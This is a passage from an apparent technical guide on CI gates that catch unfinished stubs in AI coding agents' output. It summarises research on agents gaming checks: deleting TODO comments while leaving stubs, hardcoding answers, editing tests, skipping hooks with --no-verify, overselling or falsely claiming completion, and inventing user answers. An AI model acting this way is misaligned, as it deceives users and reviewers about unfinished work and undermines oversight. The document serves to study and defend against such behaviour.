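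Whichever policy a team picks should apply only to new lines, as the scan already does. Old markers belong in a separate report that doesn't block anyone. The tree pass, however, checks every function with a changed line, so an agent that renames a parameter in an old empty function will trigger a block.

For most teams, a good starting point is to block comment tells, omission comments and empty functions in new production code, and to warn about tags without an open issue. Test files should be exempt from most of these rules, because mocks belong there. slopgate's configuration file can set a severity for each rule and list exempt paths. A team unsure about a rule can run it as a warning for a few weeks and read the findings before making it blocking.

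### How agents respond to a block

Suppose the gate rejects the refund feature because `is_already_refunded` always returns `False` below its telltale comment. The agent's best response is to write the missing lookup. If it doesn't know where the shop records past refunds, it should ask, but many agents run unattended, with nobody there to answer.

The agent may also argue that the finding is acceptable, as Richardson (2026) reports of Claude Code in *GenAI-based development platform*. Claude Code had a checklist that required it to run several checks before each commit and fix what they found. One of them, CodeScene, rates how easy code is to maintain, and Richardson required a perfect score for every file the agent changed. Claude Code often tried to justify leaving problems in place by calling them "pre-existing" or "acceptable".

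That was one reason for adding a pre-commit hook, which runs most of the same checks whether or not the agent follows the checklist. Richardson also repeats checks in GitHub's CI service and has CodeScene review each pull request. The last check now rarely fails because the hook catches nearly everything first. Claude Code has not tried to bypass the hook.

This is one developer's experience, without counts, and it concerns code quality more than stubs. The "pre-existing" excuse may also have been true in many cases, because a rule that covers whole files makes the agent responsible for every old problem in them. If a scan covers only new lines, the same excuse will usually be false.

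Some findings are acceptable, such as an empty function that a library requires, and the agent needs a way to mark them as such. The repair tool in *CodeCureAgent* (2025) judges whether a SonarQube warning is correct, then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning. It preferably suppresses a warning with a comment on the affected line, because a wider suppression could also hide warnings about future code. A placeholder scan could accept a comment such as `# scan-ok: required by the plugin interface`. The comment appears in the diff, so a reviewer can reject a bad reason.

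The agent can also delete the comment and keep the stub:

```python
def is_already_refunded(order_id):
    return False
```

The scan now reports nothing, because the constant no longer has a telltale comment beside it. If the agent removes the comment before the pull request is open, the reviewer's diff won't show that it existed.

The function behaves as before, and the shop can still refund an order twice. But the reviewer has lost the only hint that something is missing. Later searches won't find the function, and the next agent to read the file will probably treat it as finished. People may also take the passed check as evidence that the feature is complete.

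An agent can do even more damage by replacing the error in `send_refund` with `return True`. The program used to stop there, but now it reports a refund that never happened. If the agent also changes `pass` to `return None` in `notify_customer`, the refund file passes the scan with all five substitutions still in it.

### When a comment disappears, is the problem fixed?

Research on self-admitted technical debt (SATD) shows that a missing comment is poor evidence of a fix, even without a gate. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) summarises a 2017 study by Maldonado and colleagues, which found that developers of five Java projects had removed an average of 74.4% of their SATD. But the 2017 study counted a debt as removed when its comment was gone.

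Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, went back to those projects to see what had happened to the code. They left out comments that developers had only moved or reworded, and compared the syntax trees of the methods before and after each of the remaining 1,691 removals. These are their results for the five projects together:

| What happened to the code | Removals | Share |
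|---|---|---|
| The method changed | 779 | 46% |
| The whole class disappeared | 500 | 30% |
| The method disappeared | 236 | 14% |
| The method stayed the same | 176 | 10% |

So fewer than half of the removals came with a change to the method, and those changes may not have solved the problem. In the 176 cases in the last row, the comment disappeared but the code didn't change. The share of such cases was highest in the Camel project, at 17%.

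Some of those 176 removals were legitimate. In Tomcat, a developer deleted a TODO that an earlier change had probably completed, and in Gerrit, someone decided that the existing sort order was reasonable after all. But developers mentioned only about 8% of all the removals in commit messages, so a later reader usually can't tell whether someone considered the issue or just deleted the warning.

These were people maintaining their own projects, and no gate was blocking their commits over a comment. An agent that can't commit until the comment is gone has a stronger reason to delete it, so 10% may be a poor estimate for agents.

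Comparing syntax trees would also work in a gate. When the scan blocks a function, it can save the function's syntax tree, which contains no comments. If the next run finds the same tree but the comment is gone, the scan should keep blocking and report that only the comment has changed. The saved tree has to be somewhere the agent can't edit, such as the CI service. A trivial change to the code would defeat this test, so it catches only the simplest evasions.

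### Giving the agent a way to report a problem

Deleting the comment is gaming, which means passing a check without doing the work it is supposed to verify. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested whether agents game checks less when they have an official way to report problems.

Eight models from five companies worked on nine hard programming problems. The test programs were faulty, and most of them rejected some correct answers. The agents could read and edit the visible tests. A run counted as gaming if the agent hardcoded an answer or changed the test files.

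Gomez varied two things: an escalation channel, which was a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer, and a written policy against gaming, which banned hardcoded outputs and changes to the tests. The report had to include the type of problem, the agent's assessment, what it had tried and what the reviewer should do. Each model tried each problem five times in every condition, for 360 runs per condition.

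| Condition | Runs with gaming | Hardcoded answers | Changed test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 (23.6%) | 50 | 35 |
| Channel only | 54 (15.0%) | 32 | 22 |
| Policy only | 35 (9.7%) | 12 | 23 |
| Both | 19 (5.3%) | 4 | 15 |

Alone, the channel reduced gaming by about a third and the policy reduced it by more than half. Together they reduced it by 78%. Hardcoded answers, the kind of gaming closest to a substitution, fell even more, from 50 runs to 4. A short instruction in the prompt not to game the tests was much less effective than the combination and left the rate at 16.9%.

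With both measures in place, the agents solved 52.5% of the problems, compared with 50.6% without them, so the measures didn't lead them to give up. There was no detectable difference in cost. Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly named the fault in the tests.

The agents often noticed a fault without reporting it. They raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797 of the 1,800 runs, but did so in their submitted solutions in only 213. Evidently, an agent may not pass on information a user needs unless the instructions and tools encourage it to.

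Six of the eight models stopped gaming completely with both measures in place, and the remaining 19 cases all came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash gamed more often with the channel alone (28.9%) or the policy alone (31.1%) than with neither (24.4%). Such differences may be chance, since there were only 45 runs per model and condition, but they are a reason for a team to test the model it uses.

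The experiment also has limits as a guide to placeholder gates. It covered nine problems from a single benchmark, and the obstacle was a faulty test, not a missing password or an unclear request. The instructions for the channel said that reporting a problem is always better than gaming, so the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from that of the advice. This matters less for a team, which can provide both the tool and the advice.

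### A rule that rewards disclosure

An agent without access to the payment provider can't write a working `send_refund`. If the gate bans all markers, it also rejects a stub labeled as one, so the agent can pass only by disguising the stub as finished code.

A better rule is to accept an unfinished function if it raises an error when called and the pull request lists it with the reason it is unfinished. The gate then treats the possible outcomes like this:

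| What the agent delivers | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| A working function | Passes it |
| A loud error, listed in the pull request | Passes it and asks a person to decide |
| A loud error, not listed | Blocks it until the agent lists it |
| A silent stand-in with a marker | Blocks it |
| A silent stand-in without a marker | Passes it, because the scan can't see it |

Both conditions are necessary. The list informs the user before the merge, but few people will read it again a month later. The error protects anyone who runs the code later, unless surrounding code catches and discards it.

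To apply the rule, the CI job can read the pull request's description and look for the name of each function that only raises `NotImplementedError`. By default, GitHub doesn't rerun the job when someone edits the description, so the workflow also has to respond to the `edited` event. Otherwise an agent could add the missing entry and the check would still show as failed.

The error message should explain the way out, because the agent reads it just before deciding what to do next:

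```text
refunds.py:11: is_already_refunded is a stand-in.
Implement it. If you can't, raise NotImplementedError and list the
function and the reason under "Unfinished" in the pull request.
Do not delete the comment and leave the code as it is.
```

A listed stub shouldn't merge automatically, because an agent could then complete any task by listing every function as unfinished. The person who decides whether to merge it can supply the missing password, reduce the task or accept the stub for now.

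The last row of the table shows this rule's weak point. A disguised stand-in still passes, as it does under a total ban, although disguising a stub is no longer the only way to pass. Gomez's results suggest that the written instructions should also explicitly forbid disguised stand-ins, since the channel worked much better together with the policy. If reviewers routinely reject every pull request with an "Unfinished" section and send the agent back with no new information, hiding the stub becomes the easiest way to pass again.

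## How many stubs in generated code carry a marker

The share of stubs that carry a marker limits what any marker scan can find, and there is little evidence about it. The most detailed figures come from Mahmud and colleagues, who studied small models that left about 28% of their functions as stubs. Nearly two thirds of those stubs had empty bodies, which a scan finds easily. A rough calculation from the study's hand check puts the share with a marker somewhere between 51% and 84%. The studies below give examples and related counts for the much stronger coding agents that most teams use, but no comparable estimate.

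### Four small models writing C++

Mahmud and colleagues tested whether a security instruction changes a model's code or only its reasoning, and they also counted stubs. They took 166 sections from eleven public requirements documents, including those for a police case-management system, a web store and the password manager KeePass. For each section, a model planned up to five functions and then wrote them one at a time, with a few steps of reasoning before each. Every model did this twice, once when simply told to write C++ and once when asked for secure, defensive code.

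The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and DeepCoder. They each have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and are small enough to run on a laptop. Together they wrote 5,145 functions.

These models couldn't open files, look up missing details or run tests, and at most 22% of any model's sections compiled. Because they are not frontier agents, their stub rate is not a reliable way to predict how often a current agent leaves work undone. The mix of stubs is more useful because it shows which signs unfinished code tends to carry.

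A program sorted each function into one of five classes:

| Class | What the body contains | Stub? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No statements | Yes |
| Output or trivial | Only printing, constant return values or bare declarations | Yes |
| Placeholder | Wording such as "in a real implementation", "simulate" or "TODO" | Yes |
| Minimal | A few statements, no branches or loops | No |
| Logic | Branches or loops, or at least three non-trivial statements | No |

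Stubs made up 27.8% of the functions under the plain prompt and 28.5% under the secure prompt, so the secure prompt made no clear difference. Stubs with empty bodies made up 18.2% of all functions.

OpenCoder left between 41% and 49% of its functions as stubs, depending on the prompt. Qwen 3B used placeholder wording most often, in 4.8% to 9.9% of its functions. A scan tuned on one of these models would give different results on another.

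### A TODO in an empty function

It is unclear how the program classed a function like this one:

```cpp
void notify_customer(const std::string& email) {
    // TODO: send the email
}
```

Mahmud and colleagues removed comments before sorting the functions. A function containing only a TODO comment is empty once the comment is removed, although the word TODO would otherwise put it in the placeholder class. The researchers don't give the order of the tests or explain how the program found wording that usually appears in comments. They probably counted such functions as empty, which would leave their TODOs out of the placeholder figures.

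The order doesn't matter for a scan that checks both words and structure, because the function has a sign it can detect either way. It matters a great deal for a word-only search such as MAT. The placeholder class contained at least 6% of the stubs, because Qwen 3B alone contributed that many, and at most 35%, because the rest were classed as empty. But if most of the empty functions contained a TODO, a word search could have found nearly all the stubs. So the study can't show how many of its stubs contained a written marker.

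### Stubs the program missed

The program recognises a stub only if it is empty, trivial or labelled, so every stub it counts has some sign. Function 4 in the refund example, which multiplies by a fixed exchange rate, would be classed as minimal and counted as finished. Treating the stub rate as a measure of all missing work would therefore make the share of missing work that is announced 100% by definition.

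The hand check described earlier can avoid this problem. It sampled 100 functions, 20 from each of the five classes, and the program had flagged 60 of them. Measured against the first person's labels, the program had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.91, which imply that this person found 4 stubs among the 40 functions the program had not flagged. Against the second person's labels, the figures were 0.82 and 0.86, which imply 8 such stubs. The stubs that the program missed had neither an empty body nor wording that it recognised.

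To estimate the announced share, the sample has to be weighted by how common each class is. About 28% of all functions were flagged as stubs, 17% were minimal and 55% had logic. The study doesn't report which class the missed stubs came from, so there is a range of possible answers. The highest comes from the first person's labels if all 4 missed stubs were minimal:

- announced stubs: 0.65 × 28% ≈ 18.2% of all functions
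- unannounced stubs: 4/20 × 17% = 3.4%
- announced share: 18.2 / (18.2 + 3.4) ≈ 84%

The lowest comes from the second person's labels if all 8 had logic:

- announced stubs: 0.82 × 28% ≈ 23% of all functions
- unannounced stubs: 8/20 × 55% = 22%
- announced share: 23 / (23 + 22) ≈ 51%

The calculation assumes that the false alarms were spread evenly over the three stub classes. It also depends on 40 functions, so chance could move either end of the range by a lot. The two people agreed fairly well on which functions were stubs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They agreed less on whether a function did what it was meant to do (0.58), a question closer to whether it is a substitution.

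The next table sorts the evidence by sign. The first three rows are the program's own counts, including its false alarms.

| Sign | Functions | Share of all functions |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Placeholder class | 2% to 10% |
| Shape | Empty body | 18% |
| Shape | Only output, a constant or a declaration | Up to 8% |
| Neither | Stubs found only by hand | 3% to 22% |

### Reasoning about checks that the code lacks

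A stub can easily pass for finished work. The HTML validator described earlier, which the smaller Qwen model wrote under the secure prompt, approves every page, but a reviewer who read only the model's reasoning would expect the code to at least try to check the page.

The scan built earlier would miss such a function because it reports a constant return value only next to a telltale comment. The largest share of stubs it could find is therefore below the announced share calculated above.

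Mahmud and colleagues also looked for missing checks in functions with real statements. They searched the reasoning for words such as "validate" and "verify", and the code for anything resembling a check, such as a test for an empty value or a comparison of sizes. When the reasoning mentioned a check, the code had none in 66.5% of cases with the plain prompt and 50.1% with the secure prompt.

Under the plain prompt, these figures imply that at least 600 functions lacked a recognisable check but weren't classed as stubs by the program. Only about 200 of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check were stubs. If all 600 were substitutions, unannounced substitutions would be far more common than the hand check suggests.

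But many of them probably weren't. The models may have reasoned about checks that the requirements never asked for, or put them in a different function. Nobody verified this measure by hand, and it recognises only some ways of writing a check. The measure is better evidence of unreliable reasoning than of a missing function.

### What repair does to the mix

Mahmud and colleagues then gave three of the models two rounds to repair their code. (DeepCoder took about four hours per round and hardly improved.) In each round, the model revisited every section that didn't compile or still contained a stub. It received the compiler errors for functions that had them, and the original request again for functions that were missing or had no body.

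The share of planned functions that were stubs or missing fell from 28.1% to 16.5% under the plain prompt and from 29.3% to 18.0% under the secure prompt. Most of the improvement came from functions that had been missing or empty, and the second round helped less than the first.

The validator would probably have survived both rounds, because it compiles and has a body, so it triggers neither kind of feedback. Repair may thus remove the visible stubs and leave the others. Suppose a program has 100 stubs, 70 of them marked. If a repair loop fixes 40 of the marked stubs and none of the rest, 60 stubs remain, but the marked share drops from 70% to 50%. The code has improved, but a scan that finds no markers is now weaker evidence that it has no stubs.

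This matters for coding agents because they compile and test their work many times before handing it over. An error from an unfinished function is likely to come up during those runs, while a plausible constant may go unnoticed. That is a reason to expect a lower announced share in an agent's final code than in a small model's first draft. But a stronger model might label what it couldn't finish more often, which would raise the share. The repair experiment doesn't test either possibility, since Mahmud and colleagues report only the total number of stubs after each round.

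### Larger models and whole repositories

*RealBench* tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on writing 61 complete Python projects. For each project, the models received a description and diagrams listing its classes and methods. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are far behind current models but much larger than the ones in Mahmud and colleagues' study.

When the names are supplied, a model can produce a convincing outline of a program without implementing it. In one example, the constructor of the class `AutonomousNavigation` stores the starting position, but the methods for calculating a direction, moving and checking whether the vehicle has arrived contain only `pass`. A structural search would find all three methods at once.

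*RealBench* doesn't count such empty bodies, but its scores are consistent with there being many. When GPT-4o wrote the largest projects file by file, it generated 90% of the required components, but only 49% ran, and the projects passed 15% of their tests.

However, most of that gap may be unrelated to stubs. In the failed tests, 54.3% of the errors were assertion errors, which usually mean that the code ran and gave a wrong result. A method containing only `pass` can cause one, because it returns `None`, but so can an ordinary bug. One generated function contained code but ended without returning a value, so a test that expected 2 received `None`. You couldn't tell this function from an empty one by the error alone.

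Another model output omitted the required function `directory_to_markdown` and included three functions that weren't in the design. This omission belongs with the unannounced substitutions, but you can easily find it by comparing the function names in the code with those in the design.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Executable Repository-Level Code Generation via Environment Alignment*, used the newer models GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their system runs the generated project, identifies whether a failure comes from a missing software package, a broken link between files or faulty logic, and has the model revise the code up to four times. On a benchmark of 38 tasks, they read the projects that still failed and assigned each failure a main cause.

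Missing, unfinished or partly implemented code was the main cause of failure in 18.18% of Gemini 3 Pro's failed projects, and faulty logic was the main cause in 39.39%. These percentages are consistent with 33 failures, 6 of them due mainly to incomplete code. Incomplete code was still a problem for a much stronger model, even after several rounds of repair.

The 18% is a share of failed projects, not of functions, so it isn't a stub rate. A project with both a stub and a worse problem counts only under the worse problem. Pan and colleagues also didn't record whether the unfinished parts had a TODO, an empty body or no sign at all.

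### Task tags in agents' commits

Commit histories could show whether agents leave more task tags than people do, but the largest study of them doesn't report a tag count. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu and colleagues collected 302,579 commits whose metadata named one of five AI coding tools, from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They ran Pylint, ESLint and a security scanner on the changed files before and after each commit, and attributed a problem to the commit if it was new and on a changed line. They found 484,366 problems, 89.3% of them flaws that make code harder to maintain.

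The study may not have run Pylint's rule for task tags. It lists only the most frequent findings, and task tags aren't among them. The fifth most common finding in Python was unused imports, with 17,376 cases, so if the tag rule ran, it can't have reported more than that. Missing docstrings, one of Pylint's most frequent warnings with default settings, aren't listed either, which suggests that the study used only some of Pylint's rules.

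Two of the listed findings are still relevant to stubs. The most common was overly broad error handling, with 41,374 cases. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a handler that catches and ignores every error while loading a file. A handler like that can silence a raised error, as in the refund example.

The other is unused arguments, with 24,357 cases in Python. An unused argument was the only clue that function 5 in the refund example returns invented orders. But unused arguments are too common to serve as a marker by themselves, because a reviewer would have to read thousands of harmless cases to find the stubs.

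Even a tag count from these commits would need something to compare it with. Liu and colleagues left out a human baseline because developers often use AI without leaving a trace in the metadata, so a group of supposedly human commits from 2025 would contain an unknown amount of generated code.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that avoids this problem. The study will use only problems that developers fixed before 2021, when today's coding agents didn't exist. An agent will receive the original problem description and the code as it was at the time, without the later history. The researchers will then compare its fix with the developers' fix using SonarQube and two other analysis tools.

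This design would suit a comparison of task tags well, because the agent and the developer work on the same task from the same starting point. But Coppola and colleagues have published only their plan so far, and they plan to measure complexity, duplication and similar properties. They would count tags only if SonarQube's TODO rule is among the rule violations they include. They also chose three open models (GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5), so the results may not apply to the agents in the commit studies.

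Anyone counting tags also has to establish whether the developer or the agent wrote each one. In Al Mujahid and Imran's collection, developers blamed AI-generated code for a problem in 22 of the 81 comments, and in 6 of those the problem was incomplete code. In another 34, using generated code had made the developer aware of possible technical debt, as in "TODO: generated by ChatGPT, don't know how reasonable this is". Counting every TODO near generated code would wrongly attribute such comments to the agent. The before-and-after method largely prevents this, although a single commit can contain edits by both the developer and the agent.

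### Nearly 28,000 functions without a marker

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) examines a university course project from October 2026. Using coding agents, 18 pairs of students had one week to build an application with at least 100,000 lines of code.

One pair of students asked their agent how to reach that number. It replied that writing so much by hand was infeasible, suggested generating it automatically and wrote a script to do so. When they asked again, the agent raised the number of functions per file from 1,500 to about 4,000.

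The script produced seven files with 3,999 functions each, or 27,993 in total. The functions had names such as `renderModule_cart_400` and returned pieces of HTML, but the application, a delivery service called DeliveryFast, never called any of them. The functions, a large generated constant and the script itself made up 136,991 of the project's 137,733 lines. The remaining 742 lines were the real application, which was smaller than any other project in the course.

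None of this depended on a TODO or an empty body. With its default rules, the scan built earlier would skip a function that returns a fixed string without a telltale comment. If a team stopped requiring the comment, the scan could report thousands of nearly identical findings, making any real stub in the other 742 lines hard to spot.

The project also shows why a share calculated from raw counts can mislead. This one script generated more than five times as many functions as all the models in Mahmud and colleagues' study. If added to a data set as separate stubs, these functions would almost entirely determine the share of stubs that carry a marker, so a researcher should count them as one case.

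Whether the filler code counts as a substitution depends on whose request you consider. The students asked for a large volume of code and got it, but the course required a working application of a certain size, and the result was a small one with filler. The agent followed its instructions but didn't point out that the application would never use the code.

Two other teams reached the target in similar ways. One used a script to write 13,000 tests that never used the application and instead checked statements such as "179 is at most 1,000". Those tests pass whatever the application does, so they would make untested code look well tested.

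Pinto and colleagues first noticed the filler because the same few lines were repeated thousands of times. They then searched all 18 projects for duplicated code and for files that the application never reaches. The second search flagged files in 17 projects, but when the researchers read them, they confirmed filler only in the three projects that had met the target. Many of the other flagged files were loaded automatically by a web framework or were scripts that update a database. Unused code is therefore worth checking, but it isn't a marker that a gate could use to block code.

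### The range, and the missing measurement

If 51% to 84% of stubs carry a marker and a scan catches 90% of those, it finds 46% to 76% of all stubs. That is the best range these studies support, and it applies to first drafts by small models that couldn't run their own code.

The evidence on current agents shows little more than that some of their substitutions carry markers and some don't. Users report placeholder comments from Gemini. In a data-table experiment by Ma and colleagues, an agent put working code in the demo and left the library unused, with no marker to show it. Both are selected cases, so they can't be combined to estimate the share of substitutions that carry markers.

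To measure the share of stubs that carry a marker, researchers would have to draw a random sample of functions from agents' changes, including ones that no scan had flagged. They would then compare each function with the original request and record whether any stub was labeled in words, recognizable from its code structure, or neither.

*AIDev* includes the diffs for 33,596 agent pull requests from 2,807 repositories, which would be enough to count task tags and empty functions. The users' original requests are harder to recover. The data set has only 4,923 links between those pull requests and GitHub issues that describe the problem, so at most 15% of the pull requests are linked to an issue. For the rest, the main account of what the user wanted is the pull request's description, which the agent may have written.

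## What agents admit outside the code

An agent that leaves a substitution unmarked in the code may still tell the user about it. In the refund example, it could leave `recent_orders` looking finished but explain in its completion report that the function returns sample data. Agents also do the opposite, leaving a TODO in the code but calling the feature complete. Comparing the scan's findings with the completion report can reveal both mismatches.

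The studies below show how far to trust what agents write about their own work, though none of them counts stubs separately. When an agent admits that something is missing, it is usually right, but its reports that everything is done are much less reliable.

### Why an admission is worth more than silence

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, gave coding agents 25 jobs, each to build or improve another AI agent. The coding agents could try their work on sample cases, and the researchers graded it on cases the agents hadn't seen. For 15 of the jobs, they also compared each final report with a record of the commands the agent had run, the files it had delivered and the feedback it had received.

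| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

If the nine contradictions had fallen on the 61 reports at random, all nine would have been among the 40 claims of completion only about 1.6% of the time. But some of the difference probably comes from the method, because the researchers were looking for false claims of completion, and a report that admits failure contains fewer such claims. The sample is also small, so finding no contradictions in the other 21 reports is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

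Still, the asymmetry makes sense because an agent has little to gain from inventing a gap in its own work. But it may write "complete" when the work is finished, when it wrongly believes it is, or when it is hiding a gap.

Suppose an agent delivers 100 functions, of which 20 are substitutions. It admits 8 of the 20 and wrongly describes one finished function as incomplete. Of the 9 functions it calls incomplete, 8 are substitutions, so an admission raises the probability of a substitution from 20% to 89%. Of the 91 it doesn't mention, 12 are substitutions, so the lack of an admission lowers the probability only from 20% to 13%.

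A claim can be wrong even when the record doesn't contradict it. Wang and colleagues didn't count a report as contradicted just because the delivered agent failed on new cases. In the ten jobs that started from scratch, 23 reports included a claim of completion, and 6 of those claims conflicted with the record. Only three of the 50 agents built in those jobs scored above 50 out of 100, so at least 14 of the 17 uncontradicted claims were about agents that scored 50 or less.

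Some false reports described code that existed but had never run in its final form. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported safer file handling that it had written in a later version and then discarded, so the file it delivered was identical to the one it had started with. A placeholder scan would miss this because it skips unchanged files, but comparing the report with the final diff would reveal the problem.

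In the jobs that added features to existing products, 33 runs delivered something, and in 28 of those some of the new capability was missing, never called or only partly implemented. This is the finding closest to stubs. One delivered agent, meant to write documentation, left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every test and reported its run as complete. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the missing parts had a TODO or any other marker.

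Reading the source code didn't reveal which agents worked. A model graded the code of agents built from scratch, without running it. When the weakest coding model was excluded, the code of agents that scored zero in use received an average grade of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the others.

### Describing a shortcut as a success

An agent can also disclose the facts without presenting them as a problem. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) studied this in *BAITBENCH*, which looks at reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task. They gave seven agents three data-prediction tasks, each with an optional shortcut that raises the score on a visible test but fails on hidden data. In one task, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the visible test, so an agent can look up their earlier values instead of predicting, but this doesn't work for a new user.

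Two judge models agreed that the agents had reward hacked in 681 of 1,258 runs. A third model then sorted the text that the agents had written in those runs:

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Discussed only overfitting or generalisation | 225 | 33.0% |
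| Nothing relevant | 46 | 6.8% |
| No usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

Agents therefore named the shortcut or questioned its validity in 404 runs (59%), but only the 113 runs in the second row contain a clear warning. In the other 291, a reader would need to know already why the shortcut is a problem. For the refund feature, the equivalent would be "`recent_orders` returns a realistic set of orders", which is accurate but sounds positive.

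Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the method in 34.7% of its reward-hacking runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.1%, and Kimi K2.5 in none of its 34.

In half of all runs, the instructions included a rule against keeping results that depended on such shortcuts and a request to report any the agent suspected. The rule reduced reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%, but it had a larger effect on what agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 pairs of matching runs in which the agent took the shortcut both with and without the rule. With the rule, the share of runs in which the agent questioned the shortcut's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, and the share in which it presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%.

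This is a reason to ask agents explicitly for admissions, as Gomez did with the experiment's escalation channel. But even with the rule, nearly three quarters of those runs contained no clear warning.

These tasks differ from cases where an agent leaves a stub, because the code here was complete and ran, and the fault was in how it used the data. An agent told to get the best possible score may also describe its work differently from one asked to build a refund feature.

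### Overselling in real sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions. Some come from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, and the rest from the research group's own work. Transluce counted a session as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supported. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions. Whenever it called a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make the best argument against that verdict, then decide whether to uphold it.

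| Source of the sessions | Sessions | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A case was severe if the agent misled the user blatantly and persistently, or if the consequences were serious, for example when untested code went live. The 34.7% is a share of sessions, but it is close to the 37% of work reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim. The rate for Transluce's own sessions is six times lower, so the *SWE-chat* figure is a poor guide to what a particular team should expect.

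Transluce gives no separate figure for stubs, and none of the cases it describes involves one. The most similar case is a session in which the agent was supposed to ask the user about planned features. The question tool was broken and returned empty answers to all 16 questions. The agent made up the answers and saved them as the user's decisions for later agents to follow. The made-up answers stood in for missing information, but in a planning document rather than in code.

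These figures may well undercount stubs. Transluce chose not to measure laziness because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something. The judge also couldn't see the full code, so it could easily miss a stub that the agent didn't mention.

Transluce also looked for agents that weakened a check on their own work without permission. This happened in 14.7% of *SWE-chat* sessions and was severe in 1.9%, although one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases. In one of the milder cases, the agent skipped Git's hooks with `--no-verify` and then announced the pull request without mentioning this. If the placeholder scan runs only as a hook, it may report no findings because it never ran.

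### Pull request descriptions that don't match the diff

A user who wasn't watching the session may know the work only from the pull request description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 agent pull requests from *AIDev*. They gave each one a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

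The first part, scope, measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change. The second checks whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, are among the changed files. The third checks whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a clear mismatch.

There were 406 such pull requests, or 1.7%. GitHub Copilot had the highest rate at 8.7%, and Devin had the lowest at 0.4%.

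These figures count low scores rather than confirmed mismatches. On 600 pull requests that two people labelled by hand, the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, which is consistent with it catching 23 of 42 clear mismatches. Low-scoring pull requests made up about 5% of the sample but 1.7% of the full set, which tends to inflate recall, so the true rate of mismatches is probably higher than 1.7%.

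The score is close to useless for detecting stubs. Suppose an agent edits `refunds.py` and a test file, and describes its change as "Add refund support, with tests". The description is a sensible length, mentions the right files and fits the task, so it could score well even if every new function returned a constant.

Gong and colleagues hand-labelled pull requests and sorted into eight types the 432 with a partial or clear mismatch between the description and the changes. In the most common type, at 45.4%, the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes. The third type, "Placeholder/Incomplete" (18.8%), refers to generic text in the description, such as "I'm starting to work on it", not placeholder code.

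Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty. A placeholder gate needs the same check, because an empty diff always passes.

Maintainers rejected most of the mismatched pull requests but still merged 115 of them, an acceptance rate of 28.3% compared with 80.0% for the others.

*The drift-rate scoreboard* (2026) applies a simpler check to commit messages. It compares concrete claims with the list of files in the commit, and flags a message such as "tests pass" if the commit includes no test file. In 12 public repositories, 1.2% of 1,715 claims by agents failed this check. The check takes few resources and is easy to automate, but it doesn't show whether the code in the right file does what the message claims.

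### Do newer models admit less?

In *AI coding assistants are getting worse*, a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, Twiss (2026) argues that coding assistants used to fail obviously and now fail silently. Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that used a column missing from its data table. No change to the code could supply the missing data. Older models tended to point out the missing column or add a check for it, while newer ones tended to return code that ran and produced made-up values.

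This is very close to a substitution, since the code runs and puts an invented value where a real one should be. But it was a small test of one impossible request with one company's models, and the article is almost a year old, so the test didn't cover any current model. One task also isn't enough to tell a general decline in honesty from a change in how models handle this kind of error. Some users may want the program to run despite the missing column, though they still need to know that the values are invented.

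The larger studies are inconclusive. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of friction between developers and agents, but the overall rate of friction fell over the same period. In Transluce's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 oversold its work in 54.5% of sessions and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 in 17.4%. But only 46 sessions used Opus 4.7, and Transluce warns against comparing models because people used them for different tasks.

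Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more recent models. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The score doesn't include a separate rate for how often agents admit to cheating. In one example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A low score is a good reason to expect a model to take fewer shortcuts, but it doesn't show how reliably the model will report the ones it takes.

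### Comparing the report with the scan

Suppose the agent delivers the refund feature with this completion report, saved as `report.txt`:

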